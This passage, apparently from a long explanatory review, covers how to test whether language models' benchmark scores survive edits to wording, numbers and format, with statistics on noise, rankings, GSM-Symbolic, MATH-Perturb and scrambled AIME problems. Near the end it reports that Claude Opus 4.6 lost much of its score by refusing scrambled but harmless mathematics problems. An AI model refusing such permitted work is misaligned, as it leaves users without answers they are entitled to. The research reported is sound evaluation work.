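| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
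| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Every model lost 6 to 10 points to its worst word-level edit, so larger models were not much more robust to those edits. Padding lowered accuracy far more for the open models than for the two commercial ones. The table shows only the worst edit in each group, so it leaves out the edits that helped. Padding the question with spaces raised Claude's accuracy by 1.5 points, and all three kinds of paraphrase raised Llama 3.1 70B's by about 2. The word-level column also shows the worst of six edits, while the others show the worst of three.

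Some losses reflect the form of the output more than the model's ability to answer the question. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's score fell from 47.6% to 1.8% under word-level edits. Models copied the broken words into their code, producing lines such as "return numbe r", which can't run even if the logic is right. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, quotation marks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that the model often failed to give its answer in the required form.

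The scoring of unreadable answers may also have affected the results for Claude. In the main results, typos, deleted words and inserted spaces lowered its score by 4.3, 4.6 and 6.5 points. In a separate comparison that left out questions from which a program could not extract an answer, the same three edits lowered its score by an average of 2.8 points. That comparison pooled all the questions instead of giving each benchmark equal weight, so the exclusions may explain only part of the difference.

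That comparison, which tested whether step-by-step reasoning helps Claude, includes a large McNemar test. Of 83,870 questions, Claude answered 3,413 correctly only with reasoning and 1,454 correctly only without it. The net gain is 2.3 points, but whether Claude answered correctly differed between the two conditions on 5.8% of the questions. Reasoning improved stability less than accuracy, since the edits still lowered Claude's accuracy by 2.4 points with reasoning, compared with 2.8 without it.

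### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also wanted to know how much of the variation in a model's results comes from some questions being harder than others, and how much from changes in wording. They record a result *Y* as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, for every item *D* in every version *P*. The total variance then has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_D\big(\mathbb{E}_P[Y\mid D]\big)}_{V_{\text{item}}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{Var}_P(Y\mid D)\big]}_{V_{\text{prompt}}}$$

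*V*<sub>item</sub> measures how much the items' average scores differ, and *V*<sub>prompt</sub> measures how much results vary between versions of the same item. Suppose a test has three items in ten versions each. A model gets the first item right in all ten versions, the second in none and the third in five. The item averages are 1, 0 and 0.5, and their variance, *V*<sub>item</sub>, is 0.167. The variances within the items are 0, 0 and 0.25, and their average, *V*<sub>prompt</sub>, is 0.083. Differences between versions therefore account for a third of the total variance of 0.25.

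Romanou and colleagues call this share the brittleness score. It was roughly half for most of the open models and over a quarter for the commercial ones. With all the models' results combined, it was over half for MMLU and GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions).

These shares are upper bounds because the researchers ran each version only once. Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time however it is worded. Over 15 versions, it will get about 12 right and 3 wrong. The calculation attributes that variation to the wording, although the wording had no effect. A complete split needs a third part for variation between identical runs:

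$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=V_{\text{item}}+V_{\text{prompt}}+V_{\text{run}}$$

With one run per version, *V*<sub>prompt</sub> includes *V*<sub>run</sub>. Running every version at least twice would separate them, since *V*<sub>run</sub> is half the rate at which identical runs disagree. In the 500-item example, that rate is 7.6%, so *V*<sub>run</sub> is 0.038, and the total variance at 80% accuracy is 0.16. A tester with one run per version would therefore report a brittleness score of about 24% (0.038/0.16) even if wording had no effect on the model. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude at temperature zero, which removes most of the deliberate randomness, so Claude's share probably contains less of this noise. They note that some may remain, especially in models they could reach only through a provider's service.

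A brittleness score is also a proportion, so it doesn't show how much a model's results vary in absolute terms. Suppose a model answers 100 items in ten versions each and makes 20 mistakes in the 1,000 answers. Its accuracy is 98% wherever the mistakes fall, but its brittleness score is 92% if they fall on 20 different items and 0% if the model fails the same two items in every version. This fits Romanou and colleagues' explanation for MMLU, that many models have mastered most of the content, so sensitivity to wording makes up more of the remaining variation.

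### When the ranking changes

The ranking of the six open models changed in 63% of the pairings of one edit with one benchmark. This analysis excluded the two commercial models. The 63% includes any change in order, even two neighbours trading places, which would leave a rank correlation of 0.94 between the old and new orders (1 means the same order). The average correlation was 0.63 after padding with line breaks and 0.67 after the quotation-mark edit, so those edits rearranged the rankings considerably.

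For extra spaces around punctuation, it was 0.91, even though that edit changed the average accuracy of five of the six models by no more than a quarter of a point. Some of the reordering therefore probably comes from models whose scores were already too close to rank. Rerunning the unedited questions would have shown how often the order changes by chance, but each version was run only once, so there is no baseline for the 63%.

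### Stable averages, unstable items

In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (July 2026) used repeated runs to look for changes that averages conceal. They put about 21,000 characters of made-up words, each three to eight random letters long, in front of questions from four benchmarks. The words contain no information, so they shouldn't affect the answer. Eight models each answered every question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, twice with each of ten versions.

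For each question *i*, the researchers calculated the change in the share of correct answers, Δ<sub>*i*</sub>. Averaging these changes gives the usual change in accuracy. Averaging their sizes and ignoring their direction gives a measure they call instability:

$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

They also averaged the losses on the worst-affected tenth of the questions. Both measures are above zero even when the added text has no effect. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 20 runs will differ by about 13 percentage points on average by chance. Picking the worst tenth then selects the questions whose scores fell most by chance. To estimate this noise floor, Zhang and colleagues repeatedly drew simulated before and after results from the runs without added text, calculated the same two measures, and subtracted the average of each from its real value.

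These are some of their results on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, in percentage points:

| Model | Change in accuracy | Instability: observed | Noise floor | Corrected | Loss on worst tenth: observed | Noise floor | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 30.7 | 11.0 | 19.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 36.8 | 10.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 20.6 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
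| Mistral Large 3 | −3.6 | 10.2 | 1.8 | 8.3 | 56.5 | 9.2 | 47.3 |

GPT-4.1's overall accuracy did not change, because gains on other questions offset a loss of about 20 points, after correction, on its worst-affected questions. The noise floor matters most for GPT-5.5, where it accounts for about half of both measures. As a check, the researchers picked the worst-affected tenth of questions using half of the runs and measured the loss on the other half, so that bad luck in the selection could not inflate the result. The losses were similar or slightly larger, at 12.0 points for GPT-5.5 and 29.0 for GPT-5.4.

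All of these models ran without a reasoning stage. Even brief reasoning sharply reduced both measures for GPT-5.4, but going from medium to high effort did not reduce the loss on the worst tenth any further. Asking GPT-4.1 to work step by step cut that loss on MMLU-Pro from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

The questions that changed were different for each model. On MMLU-Pro, the average correlation between two models' changes was 0.00. Noise can't explain this, because each model's changes were fairly repeatable. When the researchers split one model's runs in half, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73.

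Results changed more on questions where a model was already unsure, but uncertainty didn't predict whether they would get better or worse. In one analysis, the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the change was 0.66. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers measured the two on separate runs, because an unlucky run could no longer raise both.

### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for consistency. It contains 544 text and image questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

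The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every question in a family correctly on repeated runs, their average fell to 85.8%, and the highest score was GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. The top five scored 100% when they needed only one correct answer in four tries, so they could answer these questions but didn't always do so.

A stricter measure lowers the score even of a model that makes only occasional mistakes. Four runs of four questions give 16 answers per family. If each were independently correct 97% of the time, a model would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The actual share is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

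Kelly and colleagues also favoured questions that models got wrong, keeping an original question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. With 20 tries in total, a question that every model got wrong at random 5% of the time would have a 64% chance of being kept. The scores therefore don't estimate how reliable models are on easy questions in general.

The 86% also combines inconsistency between runs of the same question with inconsistency between variations of it, and only the second could point to a shortcut. A tester could separate them by running one question 16 times and comparing the result with four runs of each of the four variations.

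### Why instability is not yet a shortcut

If a model relies on a cue, moving the cue should shift its answers in a direction the tester can predict, while general instability changes answers in no consistent direction. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the added text contained no cue to any answer, and the affected questions differed from model to model. A strong cue in the questions themselves might mislead several models on the same items. A language model sorted GPT-5.4's new mistakes on MMLU-Pro and classed 62% of them as calculation errors.

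In *Failure of contextual invariance in gender inference with large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) found that adding a little uninformative context systematically shifted which pronoun models chose. The shifts followed features that should not have mattered, such as the gender of a pronoun that referred to someone else. A tester can identify such a feature, reverse it and check whether the choices reverse too.

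Two further counts can provide evidence about whether a drop in accuracy comes from the cue or from editing in general. The first compares the targeted edit with a control edit, using the same paired test. Suppose a control of the same size lowers accuracy in the 500-item example from 80% to 76.4%, and the edit aimed at the cue lowers it to 75.6%. If 24 items are right only under the control and 20 are right only under the targeted edit, McNemar's statistic is 0.4 and *p* is about 0.55. Both edits lower accuracy, but there is no evidence that moving the cue lowers it more than the control does.

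The other is to check which wrong answers the model gave. If each question has four options and the cue points to one of the three wrong ones, about 13 of the 40 new errors should match the cue by chance, much as some of the old answers on FOLIO did. If 30 matched, that would be strong evidence that the model followed the cue, even though the net drop would still be 4.4 points.

### What a report should state

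Most of the calculations above need figures that published results often leave out. For the 500-item example, a report would give at least these:

| Figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Results before and after the edit | 360 right both times, 40 right then wrong, 18 wrong then right, 82 wrong both times |
| Net change, with its interval | A drop of 4.4 points (1.4 to 7.4) |
| Flips caused by the edit and by a rerun | 58 and 38 |
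| Drop under the control edit | 3.6 points |
| Edits tried per item, and how the tester chose among them | One, so no choice |
| Losses due to wrong keys | 8 of the 40 |

The report should also give the exact model version, the dates of the runs, the temperature, the amount of reasoning and the number of runs for each version of the questions. It should separately count refusals and answers that a program could not read, both before and after the edit. If the tester tried several edits, the report should include the results of all of them, even those that had no effect or raised the score.

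Claims about individual items require more runs than claims about averages. Even 20 runs leave a standard error of 11 percentage points on an item that the model gets right half the time. To estimate an average with a limited number of queries, a tester usually learns more from adding items than from repeating them, but still needs some repeats to measure the noise.

The tester should publish the model's answer to every item in every version and run. Other researchers can then count the flips themselves and check whether the wrong answers follow a cue the tester didn't consider.

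## What a drop proves and what a pass proves

Suppose that a model's score falls after an edit. The tester can conclude that the model relies on a shortcut only if five premises hold:

1. The edited item is valid. Otherwise the model may be right and the key wrong.
2. The edit leaves alone whatever the rule uses, or the new key takes the change into account. Otherwise a model that follows the rule should change its answer as well.
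3. The edit doesn't make the item harder or stranger for a model that follows the rule.
4. The change is larger than the noise.
5. The new errors are the ones that the shortcut predicts.

The last premise matters because a model can get worse for many reasons, but few of them would lead it to one particular wrong answer. Researchers have debated all five premises for rewritten mathematics problems.

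### GSM-Symbolic: new numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school-level word problems from GSM8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables. A program filled in each template 50 times and calculated the new answers, producing 5,000 questions that need the same steps as the originals. The researchers read ten samples per template and rechecked any question that fewer than two models answered correctly.

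They also wrote harder versions with extra clauses. One question asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after 10 minutes. A harder version adds that the price drops again after 25 minutes and that bills over $10 get a 25% discount. Another version, GSM-NoOp, adds a statement that sounds relevant but shouldn't affect the answer.

They tested 25 models. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

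| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models imitate solutions from their training data rather than reason logically. All the models they tested are now out of date, and even in 2024, changing the numbers in the questions barely affected GPT-4o's accuracy.

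Changing only the names left most scores close to the originals, while changing the numbers lowered them more. A drop from changing the names would have been easier to interpret, because names play no part in solving these problems. The solution uses the numbers, and changing them can also make the arithmetic harder.

### How many models got worse?

Mirzadeh and colleagues were struck by how much each model's accuracy varied across the 50 sets of questions. But some variation is inevitable. If a model has a chance *p* of getting each of *N* questions right, and the questions are independent, its score will have a standard deviation of

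$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For Gemma2-9b, with *p* at 79.1% and 100 questions per set, the binomial standard deviation is 4.1 points. The observed standard deviation was 3.0 points, probably because every set used the same 100 templates, some of which were reliably easy.

*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) makes this point about variation and then tests whether each model did worse on the new questions. Of the 25 models, 21 showed no significant difference, three did significantly worse, and one, Llama3-8b, did better. The results for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, two of these four, are doubtful. In the published scores, both models have exactly the same average and spread on the new questions as their instruction-tuned versions, which looks like a copying error.

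Scores may have dropped even if the difference isn't significant. Ivanova and colleagues didn't have results for individual questions, so they had to treat the original and new questions as unrelated sets. With only 100 originals, this comparison can easily miss a drop of several points. When they considered seven of the models together, they found weak evidence of a decline (*p* = 0.047).

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open models again and compared each new question with its own original. They used this model:

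$$\log\frac{P(\text{correct})}{1-P(\text{correct})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\cdot\text{Variant}+u_{\text{template}}$$

*Variant* is 0 for an original question and 1 for a new one, and *u* allows each template its own difficulty. A negative *β*<sub>1</sub> means the model did worse on the new questions. Eight of the 20 models showed a significant effect, including Gemma2-9b, which had shown none in the unpaired test. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. So the effect was real for some models, but the evidence doesn't support a claim about language models in general.

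In a reply added to their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their own test had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if that score were exact, although it came from only 100 questions. But they reject the critics' assumptions. They argue that someone who truly understands a problem will solve it whatever the names are, so the chance of success should be 1 on problems the model has already solved and 0 on the others. That may be true of an ideal reasoner, but a person who follows the right method can still slip. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, although they expect such slips to be very rare.

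### Were the sums harder?

In one original GSM8K question, a child has 62 toys. The template for that question allows only 100 to 500, so it can't produce the original. Ivanova and colleagues estimated how often two models would get all three sums in this problem right with the template's numbers and with smaller ones. Phi-3.5-mini's estimated chance was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with the smaller ones. This 4.5-point gap is close to the model's 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic as a whole. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template, so they show that arithmetic could contribute to a drop, but not how much it did.

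Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that the numbers are only slightly larger and that modern models can handle them. They checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on GSM-Symbolic. If a typical solution has four equations, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, the share of solutions without an arithmetic error would fall from 95.7% to 93.4%. Arithmetic errors would then account for about 2 points of the model's 8-point drop.

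Długosz and colleagues found that the new questions contain significantly larger numbers. To measure the effect on each model, they added up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question, so each extra digit adds about one to the total. After they allowed for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight affected models.

Długosz and colleagues also asked the models to write a short program instead of doing the sums. This removed the effect for phi-2, which suggests that phi-2 had set up the problems correctly and then miscalculated. For Gemma2-9b and Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, larger numbers explained little of the drop, which disappeared when the researchers reworded the worked examples in the prompt. They attribute these two cases to patterns learned in training, mainly because they found no other explanation, and they acknowledge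 that extreme sensitivity to the format could produce the same results.

### Were the irrelevant statements irrelevant?

The drops on GSM-NoOp were much larger, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. Another question gives today's prices and includes the fact that they were 10% lower last year. The correct total is $291, but o1-preview took off 10% and answered $261.90.

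We would expect these errors from a model that turns every number into a step of the calculation. General confusion would be unlikely to lead two models to the same wrong answer. But Mirzadeh and colleagues support this pattern with examples, and a count of the errors that used the added number would be stronger evidence.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the validity of such questions. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so for the post, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new distracting statement for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, of which 945 were usable. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of these statements to be truly irrelevant. One rejected statement was that three of a player's baskets had later turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the total. One accepted statement was that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some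 of the girls.

On the unfiltered questions, the losses were close to those in the original study. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 0 to 2 points, and none of these losses was distinguishable from zero. The post concludes that the original findings no longer describe the best models.

The difference must come from the statements rather than from better models, because the version of GPT-4o in this test dates from 2024, when GPT-4o scored 63.1% on GSM-NoOp, and its loss disappeared too. The filter may have removed statements that changed the problem, or fair ones that happened to be misleading. We can't tell which from the results, because the judge, GPT-5.5, was also a language model. If language models tend to treat every number as important, GPT-5.5 would tend to label as ambiguous the same statements that mislead other models.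 A second judge, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the statements rather than 12%, and the losses disappeared on that set as well. But the two judges often disagreed, and human ratings would be better evidence.

The post also argues that using the extra information is reasonable, because people seldom mention a number for no reason. That is a good guess about school problems, where nearly every number matters. A model that depends on this guess is still using a shortcut, though a sensible one. Giving people the same questions would show whether they make the same guess. If many of them also answered 185, the kiwi question would be a poor test of models.

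Smaller models still have trouble with distractors. *DAGGER* (2026) reports losses of 14 to 20 points for models specialised in reasoning, and up to 41 points for standard ones. Numbers belonging to someone or something related to the subject of the question lowered scores the most. Lee and colleagues measured attention inside one small reasoning model and found that much more of it went to the irrelevant text when the model answered wrongly. This is consistent with the distractors causing the errors, but the correlation doesn't prove it, and a tester with black-box access can't measure attention.

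### When the old method stops working

New numbers don't change how a problem is solved, so a model could pass GSM-Symbolic by recognising each type of problem and repeating a familiar method. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with two edited versions of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Both edits were as small as possible and changed the answer, but the original method still worked on only one of the two versions. Twelve PhD students wrote the edits, and a different annotator checked each answer.

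| Model | Original | Edited, same method | Edited, new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

The drops in the last column don't by themselves show that models were repeating old methods, because the new problems are harder by design. The annotators raised the degree of polynomials, for example, or made numbers too large for trial and error. A model that had never seen the originals would also do worse on these versions.

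Huang and colleagues therefore looked at the errors. One original problem required all the integers that satisfy an equation. The edited version changed the equation and required only the smallest integer. o1-mini answered the edited version correctly in 15 of 20 attempts. In the other five, it listed more than one integer, as the original had required. In another problem, the edit added a condition about the order in which three people give presentations. The right answer to the edited version is 1/36, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes ignored the order and gave the original answer, 1/12.

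The researchers read 20 errors from each of these two models and blamed memorised methods or assumptions for 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's. With so few errors, the 95% intervals are wide, at about 19% to 64% for o1-mini and 9% to 49% for Claude. A person also has to judge whether each mistake comes from memory or careless reading, and either could lead a model to ignore a changed condition. Models rarely repeated the old answer, which made up less than a tenth of the errors for 15 of the 18 models.

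Next, they put the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly all the models when the same method still worked on the edited problem. When it didn't, the models fixed some wrong answers but got other problems wrong that they had solved before, and most gained less than 5 points overall. Some answers would have changed on a rerun anyway, but the difference between the two cases is what one would expect if the old solution both taught the models something useful and led them to copy it.

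The clearest case of memory involves an older model, MetaMath-13B. Some of the 279 problems came from MATH's training set and the rest from its test set. MetaMath's scores were:

| Source of the problem | Original | Edited, same method |
|---|---|---|
| Training set | 32.3% | 7.3% |
| Test set | 5.2% | 7.8% |

The test-set problems act as a control. If the edits had simply made problems harder, the score should have fallen on both groups. It fell by 25 points on problems the model could have trained on and did not fall on the test-set problems. Only familiarity with the originals readily explains this pattern.

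### Scrambled problems and refusals

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, transformed the text of problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, in 13 ways without changing the mathematics. Some transformations are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives. Others reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems together letter by letter, or write the text in a zigzag across a grid. The prompt explained how to undo every transformation except the double negatives.

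GPT-5.4 lost an average of 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Two open models, Qwen3-30B and Nemotron-7B, lost 47% and 53%. All the models did relatively well when the wording changed. The open models did worst when the text was broken up into letters or arranged in a grid, and Qwen3 scored 0% on some of those tasks. Even Gemini's score on AIME 2024 problems fell from 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows to 65% when it ran up and down in columns.

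Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open models' reasoning is overfitted to ordinary text. The results are just as consistent with the models being good at mathematics but bad at decoding the edited text. A model that restores each character correctly 99.9% of the time will restore a 300-character problem without errors in only 74% of attempts, and one wrong digit can change the answer. The edit then makes the item harder for a model that follows the rule, even if a patient person could decode it with pen and paper.

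A tester could check whether poor decoding explains a drop in score by asking the model to write out the restored problem before solving it. A program can then compare this text with the original. If the model restores the text exactly but still solves fewer problems than usual, poor decoding can't be the reason.

Some failures reflect the limits of the test. When the text was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B produced an average of 27,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and scored 0%. The test limited answers to 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong, so many of these runs may have ended before the model reached an answer.

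Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mainly because it refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it looked like an attempt to get around the model's rules. A refusal is a failure for a user who wants an answer, but it isn't evidence of a shortcut, because there is no answer to compare with the one the shortcut would produce.

In a separate experiment, the researchers put several unaltered problems in one prompt and scored only the last. Accuracy on that problem fell for Claude and all the open models, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini held up well. Trouble decoding the text can't explain the drop, since the text was normal. The drop doesn't point to a shortcut either, since the earlier problems didn't suggest any particular wrong answer to the last one.

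### Failing to show a skill

Arithmetic slips, refusals and trouble with unusual text raise an older question in psychology about whether failing a task shows a lack of the underlying knowledge. Someone can know the grammar of a language and still stumble over a sentence when tired. Linguists call the knowledge competence and its use on a given occasion performance. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). He argued that when a machine fails a task that people can do, the task's constraints may have kept it from showing its competence. A fair comparison therefore has to put people and machines under similar constraints.

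Phi-2's results fit this argument. Its drop on GSM-Symbolic disappeared when a program did the arithmetic, which suggests that the drop came from calculation errors rather than an inability to reason about new problems. Llama-3-8B, which Długosz and colleagues also tested, often returned no answer after they changed the format of the worked examples, and a missing answer is poor evidence that a model can't do school mathematics.

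If a low score on edited questions doesn't prove that a model lacks a skill, because the score only measures performance, then a high score on the original questions doesn't prove that the model has the skill. Someone who blames every failure on performance but accepts every success as proof of competence has made the claim of competence impossible to refute.

The defence predicts that the failure will disappear under better conditions, so a tester can check it by supplying a calculator, a familiar format or more time. If the model then answers the edited questions as well as the originals, the defence was right. If it still makes the error that the shortcut predicts, the defence becomes much less plausible.

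A model can also have a skill and not use it, so showing that it *can* apply the rule doesn't show that it does so on the benchmark. What the model does usually matters more to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

### What a pass rules out

When a model still answers correctly after an edit, the tester can rule out a shortcut only if the edit would have exposed it. Scrambling the AIME problems, for example, doesn't change the problems or their answers, and the 2024 and 2025 competitions are public. A model that decodes the text, recognises the problem and remembers the answer will pass all 13 tests. GPT-5.4's small drop shows that it copes well with unusual text, but it is almost no evidence against memorisation.

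One way to judge a pass is to ask how likely a model that used the shortcut would have been to pass as well:

$$\frac{P(\text{rule}\mid\text{pass})}{P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{pass})}=\frac{P(\text{rule})}{P(\text{shortcut})}\times\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{rule})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{shortcut})}$$

Suppose the tester starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to follow the rule or use a particular shortcut, and that a model following the rule would pass 95% of the time. If a model using the shortcut would pass 80% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the model follows the rule only from 50% to 54%. If a model using the shortcut would pass just 10% of the time, a pass raises that probability to 90%. These figures compare the rule with only one shortcut, so they leave out any that the tester hasn't thought of.

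How much a pass proves also depends on how the edits were chosen. If a model gets all 300 randomly chosen, independent edits right, the tester can be 95% confident that it would fail less than 1% of similar edits. But a model could solve every version of a GSM-Symbolic template and still fail after a search like the one in *MSCR* had picked the most damaging word to change. A model's average score can also stay steady while its answers to individual questions change, as Thatikonda and colleagues found with edited logic problems.

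A model can also pass because it was trained on similar edits. BiDAF learned to resist AddSent's sentences but not a slightly different version of them. Mirzadeh and colleagues found something similar in mathematics when they trained Phi-3.5 on 10,000 problems with one extra clause, made from templates that weren't in the test. Its score improved slightly on other problems with one extra clause but fell on problems with two, so testing only the kind of edit used in training would have shown progress.

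### Unseen edits and new questions

A tester can make a pass more convincing by keeping one type of edit secret until the final test. If developers have trained a model on problems with new numbers, testing it on more of these would show whether it had learned to handle that edit. Changing a condition so that the old method fails, as Huang and colleagues did, would show whether the improvement extends further. The held-back edits need to expose the shortcut in a different way from the training edits, since putting new names in the same template adds little.

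GSM-Symbolic has 5,000 questions but only 100 underlying problems, all from a public benchmark, so a model may already know how to solve each of them. Newly written problems remove this advantage, as the recent Wikipedia items did in the tests of language inference. MetaMath's results show how much knowing the underlying problems can matter.

New questions can still contain the old cues, particularly if their writers follow the same instructions as before. In the strongest test, the tester therefore writes new questions and edits them in a way unfamiliar to the model, so that the suspected shortcut leads to a specific wrong answer. The tester also checks that people can solve both the original and edited versions.

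A set of edited questions loses some of its value once it becomes public. Apple released the GSM-Symbolic templates, which let Długosz and colleagues find the larger numbers but also let any later developer train on them. Apple did not release GSM-NoOp, which made it hard to train on but also kept outsiders from checking its statements. A tester can get some of both benefits by letting independent reviewers see the questions before the test, publishing them afterwards, and then writing a new set for the next round of models.
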